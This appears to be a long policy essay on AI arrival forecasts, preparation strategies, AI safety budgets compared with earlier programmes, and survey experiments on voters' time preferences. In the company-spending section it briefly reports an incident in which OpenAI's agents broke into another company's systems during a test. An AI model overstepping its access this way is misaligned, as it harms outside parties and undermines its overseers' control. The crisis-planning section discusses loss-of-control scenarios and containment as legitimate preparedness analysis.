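In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to Anthropic's staff and to American adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), puts the samples at 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model, which gave median US growth rates in 2030 of 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public. Anthropic's employees know the technology well, but they chose to work there and many of them gain if it succeeds.

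Differing definitions explain part of the spread in forecasts. An AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in 2030 and still fail the panel's test in 2040 because it did one office job badly or cost too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an extreme case from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than those in a survey from the year before. But the report found that much disagreement remains among people who use the same definition, even colleagues with similar training who look at the same data. Planners use the term deep uncertainty for cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on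 the model that would produce them.

Over short periods, the faster forecasts have done better. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic; events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters also underestimated AI's benchmark scores by the widest margin. This record is a reason to give the laboratories' dates more weight than an outsider might, but predicting the next 18 months of test scores well is only weak evidence that a forecaster can predict when AI will be able to do every office job.

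### Preparing too much or too little

A common argument for acting on the early dates, set out by Sarma and colleagues, is that preparing too little would be much worse than preparing too much. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s has only paid early for evaluation laboratories, trained staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

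The argument against preparation is that it can include regulation, and badly designed regulation favours large companies that can afford to comply, hampers open-source developers and may block defensive uses of AI. It also discourages research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Planners easily underrate these harms because they are spread out and slow to appear. The asymmetry argument also sets no limit on preparation, since its supporters can defend every further measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

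The table compares heavy and light preparation, using purely illustrative numbers. Suppose that heavy preparation costs 10 units and light preparation costs 2. If AI arrives early, it does 100 units of damage after light preparation and 50 after heavy preparation. If it arrives late, it does 20 units either way, because a society that prepared lightly has time to catch up. Each cell gives the total loss, followed by the regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best choice for that arrival date.

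| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy preparation | 60 (regret 0) | 30 (regret 8) |
| Light preparation | 102 (regret 42) | 22 (regret 0) |

Someone who wants to keep the largest possible regret small, a rule known as minimax regret, prepares heavily, because 8 is less than 42. Someone who uses probabilities prepares heavily if the chance *p* of early arrival satisfies

42*p* > 8(1 − *p*),

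which means a chance above 16%. If "early" means before 2039, the expert panel's 20% is just enough, and Hassabis's forecast is far more than enough.

With two options and two outcomes, minimax regret always picks the same option as treating the outcomes as equally likely. A planner who uses it here therefore acts as if early arrival had a 50% chance, even though the method appears not to need a forecast.

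The answer depends most on the assumption that heavy preparation works. Heavy preparation costs 8 units more than light preparation whatever happens, and it reduces the damage only if AI arrives early. If it prevented 5 units of damage instead of 50, it would be the worse choice whether or not AI arrived early, and no forecast could justify it. Soares made the same point about spending on a danger that money cannot reduce.

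Overlooked harms can also reverse this conclusion. Suppose that heavy preparation includes premature rules that delay medicines and reduce competition, raising its regret from 8 to 60 if AI arrives late. Light preparation then has the smaller maximum regret, and heavy preparation is worthwhile only if the chance of early arrival exceeds 59%. The asymmetry argument is therefore much stronger for training evaluators than for restricting what companies may build.

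### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to steer early on, when its effects are least known, and by the time they are known it is hardest to steer. Advocates of early regulation often cite the second half of the dilemma, but the first half is an equally good argument for patience. Legislators who don't yet know a technology's effects may regulate the wrong thing, and laws also become hard to change once companies and agencies have adapted to them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and actively looking for signs of error.

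Waiting also has a value that the table leaves out, because a government may learn whether AI is coming early before it has to commit itself. At the panel's 20% chance of early arrival, preparing heavily now has an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 units. Suppose instead that the government waits a few years to find out, and prepares heavily only if AI is coming early. The late start costs the same but prevents only 30 units of damage instead of 50, so the loss from early arrival rises to 80. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 22 = 33.6 units, which is lower than the loss from acting at once. On these numbers, waiting is better as long as the warning comes in time for a late start to prevent more than 18 of the 50 units.

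The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied learning of this kind in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society grows more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best course is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a more promising technology more slowly. Private companies in the model adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the damage.

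The model supports waiting to use AI, which is different from waiting to regulate it. A government that postpones all rules while companies adopt AI at full speed is doing the opposite of what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. Their result does support caution about any irreversible step, whether a regulation or a deployment.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that advanced AI will arrive suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. New methods can appear quickly, but companies must turn them into products, and workers, organisations and laws must then adapt, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, there will be time to learn from experience. They oppose drastic early measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies,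 because these would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer to improve society's resilience, its ability to absorb shocks it cannot foresee, through measures such as incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. Sarma and colleagues adopted their related point that a new AI capability favours attackers only if attackers can also overcome the practical obstacles to using it.

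Slow adoption is least plausible inside AI companies, which can put a new system to work on their own research almost at once. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with at most broad human direction rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

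Whether automating AI research leads to a sudden acceleration depends partly on how quickly research becomes harder. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because better AI then adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find, and fades if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues cited central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They described the evidence as preliminary and mixed. Experiments may need ever more computing power, and a single training run can take three months or more. AI might also surpass people in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally, which would give societies more time to prepare.

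The case for waiting is weakest if this acceleration happens, because the clearest evidence of early arrival might come when only months remain. The late start in the calculation above might then prevent very little.

### Which preparations can wait

Some preparations lose little from delay even if AI does advance that fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that a problem is safe to defer only if it arises after superintelligent help is available and no opportunity to deal with it closes before then. They were answering people who think that only the alignment of AI with its makers' goals needs work now, because aligned superintelligence could solve every other problem later and misaligned superintelligence would make the other problems irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse agreed that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up the search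 for new drugs, for instance, searching harder by hand today achieves little after that point.

Several problems fail this test. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and it would then control any later system that could have undone the damage. Other opportunities disappear for different reasons:

- **Precedents.** Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and early norms can last. The main treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
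- **Delays.** Negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing a political leader can take years, and superintelligence would not necessarily shorten the process much.
- **Ignorance of who will win.** Two rival states might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has any reason to share.

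The test depends on the order of events, not their dates, so people with very different forecasts can use it. It assumes that aligned superintelligence will eventually be available to help, which Narayanan and Kapoor would not take for granted, but slow treaties are a reason to begin early even in the gradual future they expect. The outer space example also suggests that mistakes in early rules could last for 60 years, so Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions applies to treaties too.

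Sarma and colleagues reached similar conclusions by asking what kind of evidence each policy should respond to. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can follow visible changes in wages and employment, but a government must already have the budget and administrative systems to provide it, and these take years to build. Chan and colleagues likewise argued that governments should make preparations in advance and activate them as evidence appears.

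If-then commitments apply this idea to AI companies. A company states in advance which safety measures it will take if its AI reaches a certain dangerous capability, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) identified several weaknesses. The companies' published thresholds differ, outsiders can't reliably confirm that a system has crossed one, and competition gives companies a reason not to act. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. These commitments also bind only the company and don't specify what a government would do.

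Governments also have difficulty with thresholds, which can oblige officials to review a plan but cannot replace the review. Sarma and colleagues suggested that officials should revise the assumptions behind late-arrival scenarios if, for example, AI automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% is not quite the same measure, but its rapid rise suggests that such a threshold may not be far away. Yet Sarma and colleagues advised against automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone produced a dramatic change in policy. When AI reaches a threshold, people dispute what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

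### Planning without a forecast

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top, which works poorly under deep uncertainty. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead. Defence and emergency planners have for decades used an alternative called capability-based planning. They imagine many different crises and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. They then prioritise the abilities that would be useful in many of the crises or would protect against the worst at low cost.

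Mengesha and colleagues tried this for AI in a 2026 pilot. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. To avoid picking only the scenarios that came to mind, they described each kind of crisis along three axes with two values each. For cyberattacks, the axes were whether someone intended the harm, whether a few actors or many had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted on its own or a person approved its actions. They looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight resulting combinations and, when several fitted, chose the most severe. The pilot produced 28 scenarios in total.

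A response capability is something a government is able to do in a crisis. The team defined each one as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI system, and listed 65. For each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the response capability meet a need in this scenario?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
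3. Would the response fail without it because nothing could take its place?

If the answer to the first question is no, the rating stops. Otherwise the rater scores effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. The team chose coarse scales because a few raters can produce a reliable ranking more easily than precise numbers. It then applied five decision rules, each reflecting a different strategy, to the same ratings.

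| Decision rule | A response capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps at least moderately, without the most severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without the most severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least moderately and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least moderately and has no substitute |
| Worst case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens existence |

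Coordination, in the form of mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, led the rankings under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in 4% of the scenarios, or about one of the 28. Containing deployed AI systems had the highest share under that rule, at 32%, or about nine scenarios. Coordination is useful in almost every scenario but seldom ends a crisis by itself. Containment can decide the outcome, though it matters in fewer scenarios.

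Mengesha and colleagues treat their ranking as tentative. They rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of consulting a panel of experts. The agreement between the rules is also weaker evidence than it appears. Four of the five require a response capability to help at least moderately, so they are likely to favour the same ones, and the rule that demands more gives a different order. The pilot does show that a small team can carry out the procedure, and that a shortage of expert time, rather than of scenarios, limits its size.

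The method still involves some judgement about likelihood. Without weights, every scenario counts equally, so adding more cyberattacks to the library would change which response capabilities it favours. In an American exercise in the 2000s, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The pilot's scenarios fit a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow change. The team argued that its axes make such biases visible, since readers can see which combinations it included and propose others.

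Two of the proposals that follow from the pilot are cheap enough to be worth adopting despite these doubts. A government could name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, and it could check its working relations with the laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators whose help it would need. The ratings also suggest that a government could improvise only one of the 13 response capabilities in most cases. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were rated as having no substitute, so a single gap might make the whole response fail.

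### Where the forecast still matters

Preparations of this kind are a third option in the earlier illustration. Suppose a government spends 4 units on groundwork, such as trained staff, emergency plans and legal powers that it uses only when evidence of danger appears. If this limits the damage from early arrival to 60 units, the total loss is 64 for early arrival and 24 for late arrival. Groundwork is then the best of the three options whenever the chance of early arrival is between 5% and 60%. The expert panel's 20% is well inside that range. Someone as confident as Hassabis would want heavy preparation as well, but would have no reason to oppose the groundwork. With numbers like these, people who disagree about the date by twenty years can still agree on what to do first.

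People with different forecasts would still disagree about costly or irreversible measures, such as limits on how fast companies may scale up their systems. For these measures, both the forecast and the choice of decision rule matter. A government cannot determine by calculation whether to prefer response capabilities that help a little in most crises or those that are decisive in a few, because the answer depends on how much risk it is willing to accept and whose losses it counts.

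At a 20% chance of early arrival, the groundwork must prevent at least 10 of the 100 units of damage to justify its extra cost over light preparation. Whether emergency plans and trained officials would prevent that much damage is also a judgement. It depends on how such plans perform in a real crisis and on whether governments keep paying for them when no crisis comes.

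## Budgets for AI safety and for comparable efforts

Emergency plans and trained officials are useful only with continued funding, and budgets are the most direct record of who provides it. Philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. The bodies that test AI models for the British and American governments together cost about $100 million a year. AI companies also do safety work but have published only scattered figures for it. Pledges to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, come to about $125 billion a year. The safety spending that outsiders can trace is therefore about 1.5 cents for every dollar pledged to Stargate.

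### Government budgets

The US AI testing centre, the Commerce Department body that assesses new AI models, receives $10 million a year. This is about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The institute reports its funding as £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million. The gap is much wider relative to GDP. Britain, with a GDP of roughly $4 trillion, spends $22 on its institute for every $1 million of GDP, while the United States, with a GDP of about $30 trillion, spends 33 cents. Elections alone cannot explain the difference, as with the debt and timber figures that Jacobs cited.

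Some published comparisons exaggerate the gap by mixing multi-year totals with annual sums. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives £360 million of government backing for the British institute and $10 million this year for the American centre. At £66 million a year, £360 million would last more than five years. But the institute's budget understates its resources, because it also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

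In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the US AI testing centre a permanent basis in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but was unwilling to endanger the bill's progress. Their difficulty was closer to the one Ermon described in 2017, of not knowing what to prepare. Neither man suggested that AI was too remote to justify the money or that voters would object to it, though politicians' stated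 reasons may not be their real ones.

An authorisation permits spending, but a separate appropriation provides the money. For 2026 Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.1 billion for all the agencies the bill covers, about 8,000 times the centre's present budget. It supports AI research to make America more competitive. Congress had not settled the 2027 figures in November, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and the temporary law keeping the agencies running expires on December 11. Such laws usually continue the previous year's funding, so the committee's support in June had not yet brought the centre more money.

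The American government spends far more on using AI than on testing it. In July it pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times the testing centre's annual budget, although the pledge may cover several years. Research agencies also make grants for AI safety, so the centre's budget is only part of American public spending in the field.

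Britain announced a large increase in AI security funding in October 2026. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026) describes a package of about £600 million, largely for defence against health and security threats from AI. The biggest part is for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the AI Security Institute will receive an additional £120 million. This equals almost two years of its present budget. The government presented its safety measures together with help for British AI firms in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026).

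How much of the £600 million counts as AI safety depends on the definition. The institute's money pays for testing advanced AI, whereas countermeasures against pathogens would be just as useful in a natural epidemic. Both are relevant to how well Britain is preparing for biological attacks, but only the institute's share is clearly relevant to the narrower question of whether anyone can control advanced AI.

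### Philanthropic funding

Most of the traceable money comes from philanthropists. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These sums cover technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing more people and organisations into the field). In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

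Some of Coefficient Giving's grants are as large as the budgets of government bodies. It approved $10 million, equal to a full year's funding for the US AI testing centre, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. The private laboratory Redwood Research is expected to receive more than $70 million over two years, and a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving received $160 million. Coefficient Giving attributes its urgency partly to experts now forecasting earlier dates for transformative AI. A foundation with two main donors can act on such forecasts as soon as its staff find them convincing, while Congress needs agreement among hundreds of members, many of whom have never had to consider those dates.

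The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, covers eleven funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and several entries for 2026 are estimates. The estimate for Longview Philanthropy, for example, doubles the growth in its published total over the first half of the year. For Coefficient Giving in 2025, the bulletin lists $400 million, the sum of two funds' public grants, rather than the $351 million in the foundation's own category.

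The AI safety field was tiny when the Asilomar principles appeared. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and Toby Ord's estimate that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing AI risk in 2020. Even allowing for changed definitions, funding has grown at least thirtyfold since then, so a comparison based on 2020 figures would greatly understate the present effort.

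Risk does not fall in proportion to spending. Coefficient Giving calls its dollar figures a proxy, and reports that a shortage of staff time limits its impact more than anything else. It also sees more promising projects than people to work on them. These shortages support the worry that a sudden $100 billion a year would be hard to spend well. They are also a reason to start early, since organisations need time to hire and plan. Coefficient Giving likewise considers money received today worth more than money received in two years.

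### What companies spend

Companies publish far more about their spending on computing power than about their spending on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024 and Stargate's pledges at $500 billion over four years. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing power (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's total computing commitments are roughly $800 billion. The Stargate and Anthropic figures are plans and pledges for future years, so they are not comparable with one year's safety grants.

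The best-known commitment to AI safety was OpenAI's 2023 pledge, recounted by Gan, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The pledged amount was fixed while OpenAI's total computing power kept growing. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock would be 1.25% of its stock four years later. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024, less than a year after making the pledge.

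Newer commitments are larger but less clearly for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence for essential services in the United States, including AI tools, training and technical help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) links the timing to scrutiny after a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The programme may well reduce the damage from AI-assisted attacks, but it also brings OpenAI's products to new users and does not directly make the company's agents easier to control. If all of it counted as safety spending, OpenAI would rival Coefficient Giving as a funder.

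Gifts in kind are also hard to value. OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That figure is presumably what a customer would pay for the credits, and providing them may cost the companies much less.

Pledged money may also take years to be spent. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* records no AI safety grants from the foundation in 2025 and estimates $250 million for 2026, which is 1% of the pledge.

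Even full access to a company's accounts would not settle how much it spends on safety because, as Gan points out, safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Headcounts have the same problem. Readers of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an attempt to count the people working in the field, objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. The analysis also relied on guesses about what fraction of the staff at some organisations worked on AI safety.

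### Safety spending as a share of AI investment and GDP

The table compares the main annual figures with Stargate's pledges, spread evenly over four years. Each figure would be a smaller percentage of the whole industry's investment, because Stargate is just one programme. The GDP column uses American GDP, except for the British institute.

| What the money is for | Amount a year | Share of Stargate's pledges | Per $1 million of GDP | Source |
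|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI testing centre, 2026 | $10 million | 0.008% | $0.33 | ABC News |
| The same centre under the House bill, 2027–2032 | $20 million | 0.016% | $0.67 | Roll Call |
| The same centre under the withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 0.08% | $3.33 | Roll Call |
| UK AI Security Institute, before the October increase | £66 million ($88 million) | 0.07% | $22 | AI Security Institute |
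| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grants, 2025 | $351 million | 0.28% | $12 | Coefficient Giving |
| The same grants, 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | 0.8% | $33 | Coefficient Giving |
| AI safety grants by eleven funders, 2026 (expected) | $1.8 billion | 1.4% | $60 | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Stargate data centres | $125 billion | 100% | $4,200 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |

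In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set the most ambitious benchmark, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The table's percentages can't be compared directly with this benchmark, because much of Stargate's money pays for buildings and chips that will serve customers. But if only a tenth of Stargate's pledges were for research, a third of that would be about $4.2 billion a year, more than twice what all eleven philanthropic funders expect to give.

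Computing power allows a closer comparison. In Gan's starting case, safety gets 5% of a laboratory's computing power, one-eleventh of the 55% used for research. Raising safety's share to a third of research computing power would take about 18% of the laboratory's total. These shares are assumptions, but Gan also cites one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to purposes other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research, a third of it would be about 24% of the laboratory's total spending on computing power. The proposal would require a large change in how laboratories use their chips.

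A fixed share is simple to state and makes safety work grow along with AI, but by Soares's rule the budget should depend on what another dollar would achieve, not on what companies spend. A company could also meet the target by reclassifying existing research as safety work, or by cutting capability research without adding any safety work.

Cost-benefit analyses give different benchmarks for spending on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley's package included at most $1 billion a year for AI safety and governance. Philanthropists now spend more than that, while the US AI testing centre receives 1% of it. The smallest programme that Jones considered easy to justify, $100 billion a year, is more than 50 times the philanthropic total. Ten years of the centre's present budget would cost $100 million. That would be worth paying if it lowered the risk of extinction by just one chance in 25 million, using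 Jones's value of about $7.5 million for an American life after a decade. It is therefore much easier to argue that the centre has too little money than to say how much would be enough.

### What earlier programmes set aside

Two American research programmes reserved money for studying their own consequences. The better known is the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, who first led the work at the National Institutes of Health, promised early on to spend part of the budget on ethical, legal and social questions. The institutes set aside 3% at first and later 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other American funder, set aside about 3%.

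The set-aside gave scholars steady funding to study problems such as genetic discrimination before testing was common, but it did not oblige anyone to act on their findings. Congress did not pass a general law against genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers until 2008, 18 years after the project began.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates US federal research on materials engineered at the scale of atoms and molecules, had a similar programme on risks to health and the environment. For 2006 its agencies reported $37.7 million of such research, nearly 3% of the initiative's budget, and the share later rose above 5%. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, reported that 22 of the 119 projects behind the 2006 figure were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of those 22 were about using nanotechnology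 to clean up pollution or detect hazards. It is similarly unclear whether Britain's plan to detect biological threats with AI should count as AI safety spending.

Setting aside 3% to 5% of Stargate's pledges would provide $3.75 billion to $6.25 billion a year. Unless companies' unpublished safety spending is large, AI safety therefore receives a smaller share than the earlier programmes set aside, even though their shares were far below the proposed one-third. The comparison favours the earlier programmes in one respect, because their percentages applied to research budgets, while Stargate's pledges are mostly for infrastructure.

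The earlier programmes also had public agencies that could reserve part of the money. Private investors provide most of the money for AI, so a government would have to impose a set-aside on them by law or persuade them to accept one. A government could more easily apply the rule to its own spending. Five per cent of the $5 billion that the United States pledged for AI in science would be $250 million, enough to fund the testing centre for 25 years at its present budget.

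### The price of protection from asteroids

Spending on AI safety may be low because the danger is speculative. Asteroids are a useful comparison because astronomers can estimate how often they strike, and because NASA's DART mission deflected a harmless one in 2022. In 2005 Congress required NASA to find and track at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres across or larger by 2020, but provided little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015.

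Chevalier worked out what value of an American life would justify the amount the United States spent:

1. **The original risk.** An asteroid that might end civilisation arrives with a probability of about 1 in 700,000 a year. A smaller "city-killer" has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, and a 2% chance of hitting the United States, which covers about 2% of the earth's surface. Together these give 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.4 chances in a million each year.
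2. **The reduction.** Chevalier guessed that NASA's work had halved the risk. That removes 1.2 chances in a million a year, or 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years.
3. **The lives.** With 340 million Americans, the reduction saves 340,000,000 × 0.000012 = 4,080 lives in expectation.
4. **The price.** The programme cost about $3 billion on a generous estimate, and $3 billion ÷ 4,080 is about $735,000 a life.

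Chevalier rounded the answer to $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark taken from Jones's work. The calculation understates the price by treating a city-killer asteroid that hits the United States as if it killed the whole population. Counting only the larger asteroids raises the price to about $1.2 million, still less than a sixth of the benchmark. Adjusting the price downward is also reasonable, because the calculation counts only ten years of protection, while Chevalier thought the reduction was permanent as long as NASA kept up its monitoring.

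A low cost per life saved does not by itself prove that a government spends too little. Smoke alarms save lives cheaply, but a household that already has enough gains little by buying more. Chevalier therefore assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that further money would reduce the risk as cheaply as the first $3 billion did. If the easiest work is already done, saving the next life would cost more. Chevalier acknowledged this, and also that DART may have worked better than its planners expected, but still judged that spending was probably low.

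One possible explanation is that the public has difficulty with small probabilities. People may want protection from extinction but be unable to tell whether a budget is adequate, so they put little pressure on politicians to raise it. Chevalier expected this problem to be worse for AI, where experts' probability estimates are subjective and vary widely. In the 2026 budgets, Congress and the President maintained spending on planetary defence but cut spending on AI risk.

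Countries can also free-ride on one another. Deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, so each country can hope that another will pay. Most countries spend little or nothing on asteroid defence. Europe's Hera mission, launched in 2024 to examine the asteroid that DART hit, cost about $398 million over several years. By a generous estimate, the European Union spends half as much per person as the United States, but European incomes and official values of life are also about half as high, so both fall short of the benchmark by a similar proportion.

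Free-riding explains why some countries spend nothing better than it explains why the United States did not spend more. Chevalier's calculation, like Shulman and Thornley's, counts only American lives, so the United States would have gained from spending more even if no other country contributed. With AI, other countries could also increase the danger, rather than just decline to pay for reducing it. If the United States slowed its own companies for safety, a country eager for quick economic gains might speed up.

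If people instead care less about extinction than the sum of individual losses implies, a low budget might reflect what the public wants. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, which Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and 9% thought NASA should not do it at all. These answers make indifference to extinction unlikely. But respondents did not have to give anything up, so the survey doesn't measure how much of their income they would pay for protection.

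## Surveys and experiments with voters and politicians

In the 2023 survey that Jones cited, about 70% of AI researchers wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. Like Pew's question about asteroid defence, the question did not mention a cost. Political scientists and psychologists have therefore run survey experiments that attach a cost, a date or a competing use to a policy and randomly vary that detail between respondents. Because the variation is random, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the detail that changed.

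Most of these experiments concern pensions, roads, floods and climate change. They matter for AI because they test a common explanation of political short-termism, that voters care too little about the future to let politicians prepare for it. The experiments give this explanation only limited support. Voters prefer benefits that come soon, but the preference is fairly weak, and in several studies much of it seems to come from doubt that governments will keep their promises.

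### A pension reform with different dates

Impatience, which economists call positive time preference, means valuing a benefit less simply because it comes later. It is only one possible reason voters might dislike slow policies. Distant benefits may also attract less attention because they offer nothing vivid to see. Or voters may doubt that the benefits will arrive, since a long plan has more chances to go wrong and a later government may spend the money on something else. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) pointed out that favouring near-term problems may reflect a rational preference for more certain outcomes. The distinction matters in practice because a politician can do little about impatience but might overcome doubt with a more believable plan.

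Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave a representative sample of 1,067 American adults a short briefing on Social Security, the country's public pension programme. Respondents read that the programme would run short of money in 5, 10 or 40 years, with the number chosen at random. If the government did nothing, taxes would then rise by $300 a year and pensions would fall by $300 a year. A reform could prevent this by immediately raising taxes and cutting pensions by much smaller amounts, and saving the proceeds. In the main comparison, the costs and benefits of the reform were the same whichever date people saw.

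About 41% of respondents supported the reform. Jacobs and Matthews combined three questions about it into a scale from 0 to 1, on which support averaged 0.40. Support was 0.10 lower when the crisis was 40 years away than when it was five years away, a difference about as large as the gap between people with and without a university degree. Roughly half of the drop came between five and ten years. The drop between ten and 40 years was too small to rule out chance.

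The experiment may understate the effect of a long delay, because many people did not accept the date they read. Jacobs and Matthews asked participants afterwards when the programme would run into trouble, and the median answer among those who had read 40 years was 20 years.

Even a patient person who calculated the returns might have preferred the earlier date, because paying now to avoid a fixed loss is a much better investment if the loss is close. The reform's implied return was about 15% a year in the five-year version and about 2% in the 40-year version. To rule this explanation out, Jacobs and Matthews gave other respondents versions in which the later benefit was large enough to keep the return at 2.9% a year. This made no detectable difference. People took account of the date but did not seem to ask for a larger reward in exchange for waiting, so their answers should not be read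 as careful calculations.

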